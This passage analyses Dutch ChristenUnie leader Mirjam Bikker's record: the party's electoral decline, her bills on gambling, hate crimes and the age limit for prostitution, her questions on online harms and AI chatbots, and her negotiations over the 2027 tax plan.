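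By January 2026 the ChristenUnie's three former coalition partners, D66, the VVD and the CDA, were preparing to govern together. On 25 February they defended their plans in the House as a minority cabinet with 66 seats, led by Rob Jetten of D66. The ChristenUnie's five seats had completed a majority in 2021, but its three would now have brought the coalition to only 69, seven short of a majority. Bikker had ruled out taking part, and the others had little reason to press her.

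### From power to the margin

For its tenth anniversary, the ChristenUnie published a book called *From the margin to power*. Van der List reverses the title in his foreword, writing that the party seems to have gone from power to the margin since Segers handed the leadership to Bikker. He describes himself as an agnostic and a somewhat right-wing liberal who disagrees with many of the party's positions, though he also calls it a model of decency. His remark is hard to dispute as a description, but readers may easily take it to mean that Bikker caused the decline, when he says only that it came after the handover.

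The timing is evidence against that. The decline began with the provincial elections of March 2023, when the party fell from 4.9 to 3.7 per cent. Bikker had been leader for two months. The quarrel over asylum and the leftward drift that Bouwman, a hostile critic, blames for the losses both began before she took over. He quotes Paul Blokhuis, who called himself left-wing in 2019 while he was a state secretary.

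The coalition's unpopularity explains even more of the loss. All four parties lost seats in November 2023, and their combined total dropped from 78 to 41. The ChristenUnie fell from five seats to three, a larger proportional loss than the VVD's but much smaller than those of D66 and the CDA. Even if it had kept all five, the old coalition would have been far short of a majority, so no ChristenUnie leader could have saved the party's place in government that autumn. Bikker did hasten the coalition's end by refusing Rutte's proposal, since the next regular election was not due until March 2025.

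Competition from new parties is a weaker explanation for the ChristenUnie's losses. In 2023, the farmers' party BBB and New Social Contract, founded by the former Christian Democrat Pieter Omtzigt, both appealed to potential ChristenUnie voters, and Omtzigt's party won twenty seats in its first election. But it lost all twenty in 2025, when the CDA rose from five seats to eighteen and the ChristenUnie lost another 11,000 votes.

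This makes 2025 the more telling result for Bikker. The party's own inquiry found that being in government had blurred its voice. If so, about sixteen months in opposition since July 2024 should have helped to restore it. Bikker told the congress in June that disappointed people were coming back. If they were, others must have left. Sixteen months may be too short to win back voters who have lost the habit of voting for a Christian party. But by then the party had campaigned twice under her leadership, and she could no longer attribute the result to a cabinet the party had joined under Segers.

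## Her work in parliament as party leader

The ChristenUnie stayed in government until July 2024, when a cabinet led by Dick Schoof took over and Bikker became an opposition leader with a parliamentary group of three. In an interview for the broadcaster EO, written up by Van der Veen, she admitted she felt more relaxed. As a coalition leader, she had consulted the other parties before commenting because she did not want to alarm them. She also said that a party with good proposals could still make progress from opposition.

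### What three seats can do

A small group has largely the same formal powers as a large one. Any member can put written questions to a minister. A member can also propose a motion, which asks the government to do something but does not oblige it, or introduce an initiative bill. The Council of State advises on such a bill before the House debates it. Motions and bills need a majority, so in a full House Bikker's group needs 73 other votes.

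In *Bouwen aan samenleving van hoop*, her speech to the party congress in November 2024, Bikker said that the ChristenUnie got more motions adopted than any other opposition party. This suggests that her group is good at finding majorities. But a party also scores well on this measure if it proposes things that most of the House already wants, and the government can choose not to carry out an adopted motion.

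Three seats matter most when a government is just short of a majority. Bikker was in that position in the autumn of 2026.

### Gambling

The Netherlands legalised online gambling in 2021. The aim was for licensed companies to draw people who were already gambling on illegal sites to ones the state could supervise. Bikker told the September 2023 congress that this had been "boundlessly naive" and that the market had come to revolve around greed.

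She had earlier campaigned for a national rapporteur on addictions, who would show what addiction does to young people. By the time of that speech, the rapporteur was at work and, she said, already sounding the alarm. She credited the ChristenUnie with creating the post, which is plausible because the party was in government and one of its members, Maarten van Ooijen, was state secretary at the health ministry.

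In early 2024 Bikker introduced a motion on limits to what gamblers can spend. Such limits cap players' losses while keeping gambling legal. They work poorly if each site applies its own, because a player who reaches the limit on one site can continue on another.

By November she was complaining that the cabinet wanted to wait for endless evaluations, although the reports on the harm to young people were clear. That month she and Michiel van Nispen of the Socialist Party announced their own bill. Her ultimate aim goes well beyond spending limits, and in her pamphlet for the ChristenUnie she calls for an end to the gambling sector.

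The main argument against a ban is that it would drive players back to illegal sites, which have no reason to check a player's age or turn away an addict. This argument is strongest in the case of people who are already addicted, as they are the least likely to stop when a legal site closes. Bikker is mainly concerned with young people who might never have started gambling without a legal and heavily advertised market.

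Both effects are likely, so the case for a ban depends on how many new gamblers it would prevent and how many existing ones it would drive to unlicensed sites. Even if she is right that the gambling law was naive, and licensing attracted too many new players, closing the licensed sites now would not simply restore the situation before 2021, because many of those players have since acquired the habit. A ban on advertising is easier to defend, since it would mostly affect people who do not gamble yet.

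### Heavier sentences for hate crimes

Bikker had more success with a bill on hate crimes, which she defended with Frans Timmermans, then the leader of the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA. The bill makes a discriminatory motive a ground for a heavier sentence. The House passed it in December 2024.

She had explained her reasons at the congress a few weeks earlier, after the violence in Amsterdam on 7 November had shaken the Jewish community. She described a mother, close to tears, who had asked her children to hide their Star of David necklaces, and a rabbi whose community was shrinking because people no longer dared to live in the Netherlands. An alderman had phoned her about two girls whose headscarves had been torn off. Bikker said that freedom of religion was for everyone, so the bill covers other forms of discrimination as well as antisemitism.

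One objection is that the bill adds little, since judges could already consider motive when sentencing. Another is that motives are hard to prove. A suspect who insults the victim's religion during a fight may have attacked because of that religion, or may have been quarrelling about something else. Some liberals also object in principle that the state should punish actions, not thoughts.

The last objection is weaker than it sounds, because criminal law already distinguishes acts by their intention, as with murder and manslaughter. A supporter can add that attacking someone for wearing a headscarf also frightens others who wear one, so it does more harm than an ordinary assault. It is more doubtful whether heavier sentences deter such attacks, since the attackers probably don't know the maximum penalty.

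### Punishing the clients of young sex workers

In November 2026 Bikker sent the Council of State an initiative bill that would raise the minimum age for prostitution from 18 to 21. It would make the age limit that Utrecht adopted in 2013 national. The bill would punish the client, not the sex worker, and according to Drimble's *ChristenUnie wil celstraf voor wie seks koopt bij jongeren onder de 21* (2026), the client could go to prison. It also covers paid sexual acts by webcam. After the Council gives its advice, the bill still has to pass the House and the Senate.

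Bikker defended the bill on the radio, according to NPO Radio 1's *Bikker (CU) wil klanten van sekswerkers onder de 21 strafbaar stellen*. She argued that people between 18 and 21 are still developing and especially vulnerable to manipulation and trafficking. She said many women choose prostitution because they are in a vulnerable position, so she did not want the law to lead to a hunt for them.

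Eve de Jong, a sex worker who belongs to an alliance against stigma, opposed the bill. She expected young sex workers to keep working where social workers and the authorities could no longer see them. Clients who risk prosecution would be less willing to give the personal details that sex workers use to screen them. She also feared that sex workers and clients would be less likely to report violence to the police.

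Bikker replied that there is already a great deal of illegal prostitution and exploitation in the Netherlands, and that abuses also occur in the licensed sector, as they did at the Utrecht windows. This does not answer De Jong's argument that the bill would make matters worse, because exploitation that exists under the present law could still increase under a stricter one.

Her better argument comes from visits to Romania and Hungary. She said people there told her that their countries find trafficking hard to fight because prostitution is legal in the Netherlands from the age of 18. A higher age limit might make it less profitable to recruit eighteen-year-olds in those countries for the Dutch market. If so, the bill could protect women who have not yet come to the Netherlands, but make work more dangerous for some who are already in the country. Much would depend on whether police go after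 clients often enough to reduce demand.

Bikker defended the bill's age limit of 21 by pointing to smoking and financial responsibilities as areas where young people need extra protection. Opponents could argue that a twenty-year-old is an adult in nearly every other respect, including the right to vote.

### Children online and AI

Bikker herself has said little about AI. Her congress speeches of 2023 and 2024 do not mention it. Her clearest statement is in *Vragen van het lid Bikker (ChristenUnie)* (2025), a set of eight written questions about suicide prevention that she submitted on 16 September 2025. The first four concern local safety measures, such as signs and cameras at a bridge near Gorinchem, and the other four concern AI.

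The Dutch data protection authority had called for changes to AI chatbots to reduce the risk of mental harm. Bikker asked what the government thought of this and what powers it would have to force companies to change their chatbots once the European AI Act applied. She also asked when it would choose the Dutch supervisor for that law. Finally, she asked whether the government had a policy on AI and suicide prevention and, if not, whether it would explore adding one to the national agenda.

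These are practical questions, mostly about who can enforce what, and do not amount to a position on AI in general. State secretary Tielen gave the government's first response in a notice of 7 October, saying she needed more time to consult other ministries (Bikker and Tielen, *Vragen van het lid Bikker (ChristenUnie)*, 2025).

Bikker got fuller answers to ten questions about sadistic online networks, which she submitted on 23 October 2025, six days before the election. Reporters had just revealed that the leader of one such network was in custody on suspicion of terrorism. The questions concerned "764", a loose collection of chat groups that prey on children and vulnerable adults. Some members glorify violence and sexual abuse for its own sake, and the wider community also incites people to harm themselves.

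Justice minister Van Oosten answered Bikker's questions on 10 December in *Vragen van het lid Bikker (ChristenUnie)* (Bikker and Van Oosten, 2025). Police knew of several suspects, participants and victims in the Netherlands, but he could not say how large the network was, because groups keep appearing and disappearing in closed channels. Hosting companies must remove terrorist material within an hour of an official order. The government depends on the platforms to deal with material that is harmful but legal.

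The minister was evasive on two points. When Bikker asked whether police, prosecutors and the intelligence services had enough capacity, he answered that the cabinet considered enough capacity important. When she asked whether platforms did enough to stop the recruitment of victims, he said that malicious users could still get around their moderation, which came close to a no. He did say he was willing to examine whether an additional European duty of care for platforms was desirable and feasible, a modest commitment that Bikker can hold later ministers to.

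Don Ceder, her colleague in the parliamentary group, developed the party's detailed proposals on children's rights online. In April 2025 he presented a policy paper with Jesse Six Dijkstra of New Social Contract. Their proposals included better age checks, a "red button" with which young people could erase their personal data, and more physical places for them to meet.

The government's response, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken, 2025), was friendly and mostly noncommittal. The state secretary did not yet have a clear answer on whether social media needed a legal minimum age. He had commissioned a study of a European age-check app. Ceder and Six Dijkstra also wanted to promote simple phones without social media, and he agreed to recommend these to parents as a tip.

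Bikker writes in her pamphlet that families, schools, churches and clubs all have a part in relieving the pressure on young people, but that the government must act where social media companies abuse their power over children. She wants both the Netherlands and Europe to limit that power. Her view of gambling follows the same reasoning, that a company profits from a habit young users find hard to control.

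Members have pushed the party towards firmer measures on social media. The ChristenUnie's *Overzicht moties en amendementen met preadviezen* (2024), prepared for the March 2024 congress, includes an amendment on properly enforcing age limits for social media and recommends adopting it. At the congress of 28 November 2026, the party's youth wing, PerspectieF, presented a manifesto and three motions on the harm social media does to young people. Drimble's *ChristenUnie-jongeren overtuigen moederpartij om met stevige maatregelen te komen* (2026) reports that the young members won the party over.

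### Deals with the Schoof cabinet

The Schoof cabinet had a majority in the House but not in the Senate, so it needed opposition votes to pass its budget. In her November 2024 speech Bikker said that she would not oppose the cabinet for the sake of opposing it. The ChristenUnie had just worked with the CDA, D66 and the SGP (another small Christian party) to save the tax deduction for charitable gifts and stop an increase in VAT. She gave most of the credit to Pieter Grinwis, the third member of her group.

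In December the ChristenUnie joined other opposition parties in a deal that reversed 750 million euros of education cuts but left others in place. Critics on the left could therefore accuse Bikker of helping to pass an unpopular budget, though she could argue that schools and universities would have lost more without her.

Bikker's group voted against the asylum budget because the cabinet wanted to scrap the law that spreads asylum seekers across municipalities, a law the ChristenUnie had helped to secure in 2022. She was also furious about the cabinet's attempts to get around the normal legal route, which she called "legal goat paths", and said during the debate that she had put aside her prepared text to address them.

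### The Jetten cabinet and the 2026 tax plan

Rob Jetten's minority cabinet needed the support of other parties in the House as well, but this did not give Bikker influence over everything. Drimble's *CU-leider Bikker haalt uit naar ´liberale dramagenda´ kabinet* (2026) reports that at a congress in Harderwijk on 6 June, she accused the cabinet of lacking the restraint it had promised on medical ethics. She objected most to a new law on the use of embryos for scientific research. The law had passed despite her party's opposition, because liberal parties inside and outside the coalition can form a majority on such subjects without her.

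The coalition did need her support on taxes. In September Bikker said she would not support the 2027 tax plan without changes, because it put too much of the burden on "hard workers and ordinary families". According to Nieuws.nl's *Bikker* (2026), she wanted the cabinet to protect the chronically ill from accumulating care costs, and to tax wealth more and work less. She also criticised an increase in the tax credit for people in work, which she said would put single-earner households further behind two-income couples.

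The coalition parties also disagreed among themselves. On 28 October, before a meeting about the plan, Bikker told the cabinet to decide on its own position first, according to Nieuws.nl's *Bikker aan kabinet* (2026).

On 3 November the cabinet offered changes to its tax plan. It found 347 million euros to cancel the "freedom contribution", a rise in income tax to pay for defence, and it kept a tax deduction for the chronically ill. Bikker welcomed both changes, according to Nieuws.nl's *ChristenUnie positief over aanpassing belastingplan* (2026), but still worried about the funding and feasibility of the plans for box 3, the part of income tax that covers savings and investments. The day before, the Council of State had advised the cabinet to withdraw those plans and write new ones for 2030.

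Her approval of the first change is in tension with her support in June 2025 for higher defence spending, since the country still has to pay for it. She can reconcile the two positions by asking the wealthy to pay a larger share, as she had demanded in September.

By 6 November the coalition could count on the ChristenUnie, the pensioners' party 50PLUS and Groep Markuszower, a breakaway from the PVV. Hart van Nederland's *Belastingplan nog lang niet rond* (2026) reports that together they had 78 seats. Without the three seats of Bikker's party, they would have been one short of a majority. The tax plan would still have had a majority without 50PLUS's two seats.

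That majority soon fell apart. D66 and the CDA made a deal with two opposition parties, PRO (the successor to GroenLinks-PvdA) and the pro-European Volt. Their amendment moved a tax increase from work to wealth, mainly through a higher rate on investment returns above 60,000 euros a year. Hart van Nederland's *VVD-fractie Eerste Kamer gaat voor belastingplan stemmen* (2026) puts the sum at a billion euros, 400 million of which the parties still had to find by limiting tax breaks. The VVD said it would vote against the whole tax plan if the amendment passed.

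The amendment did much of what Bikker had asked for in September, but her response was cool. Nieuws.nl's *Complimenten Bikker voor aanpassing PRO-plan, stem nog onzek* (2026) reports that she complimented the amendment's sponsors on dropping some "disastrous" ideas and added that the choices were not hers. She was more concerned about the plan as a whole, and complained that the parties had reduced the national interest to an amendment worth less than a billion euros in a plan covering 500 billion.

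On the evening of 12 November the House passed the tax plan with the amendment. The VVD voted against its own minister. D66, the CDA, PRO, the ChristenUnie, DENK, the Party for the Animals, 50PLUS and Volt voted in favour, according to Dagblad010's *Belastingplan komt nog vier zetels tekort in Eerste Kamer* (2026). Going by the 2025 election results, these eight parties had 76 seats, the smallest possible majority. Bikker's party could have defeated the plan by voting against it, as could any of the others, including Volt with its single seat.

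Bikker got much of what she wanted. The chronically ill kept their deduction and workers were spared the defence contribution. The wealthy will also pay more, though that was thanks to PRO and Volt. She worked closely with 50PLUS during the negotiations, and Dagblad010 mentions further promises on care and the elderly. Reports of the outcome mention no concession on single-earner households.

The vote set off four days of crisis talks in the coalition. VVD leader Dilan Yeşilgöz called the minority cabinet a failed experiment. The three parties then reconciled, agreeing on more money for small businesses and an inquiry into how the cabinet should work with the House. Dagblad010's *VVD-fractie Eerste Kamer gaat voor belastingplan stemmen* (2026) reports that the VVD's senators decided on 17 November to vote for the plan after all. Their leader, Tanja Klip-Martin, said that senators should look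 mainly at whether legislation is careful, much as Bikker had written when she left the Senate. With the VVD's nine seats, the plan seems almost certain to pass. The Senate plans to debate it on 7 December.

At the congress in Ede on 28 November, Bikker contrasted the VVD's conduct with that of her own party, which she said had taken responsibility. She criticised an "all-or-nothing mentality" among parties that want to carry out their whole manifesto in a day, and praised 50PLUS, D66 and the CDA for looking for majorities across political divides.

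A VVD member could remind Bikker of July 2023, when she said that principles were not for sale and the cabinet fell. She could answer that she had refused a measure that would have kept refugee families apart, whereas the VVD had rejected an entire tax plan because of a small part of it. But the VVD also considered that small part a matter of principle, and each party decides for itself which principles justify a crisis.
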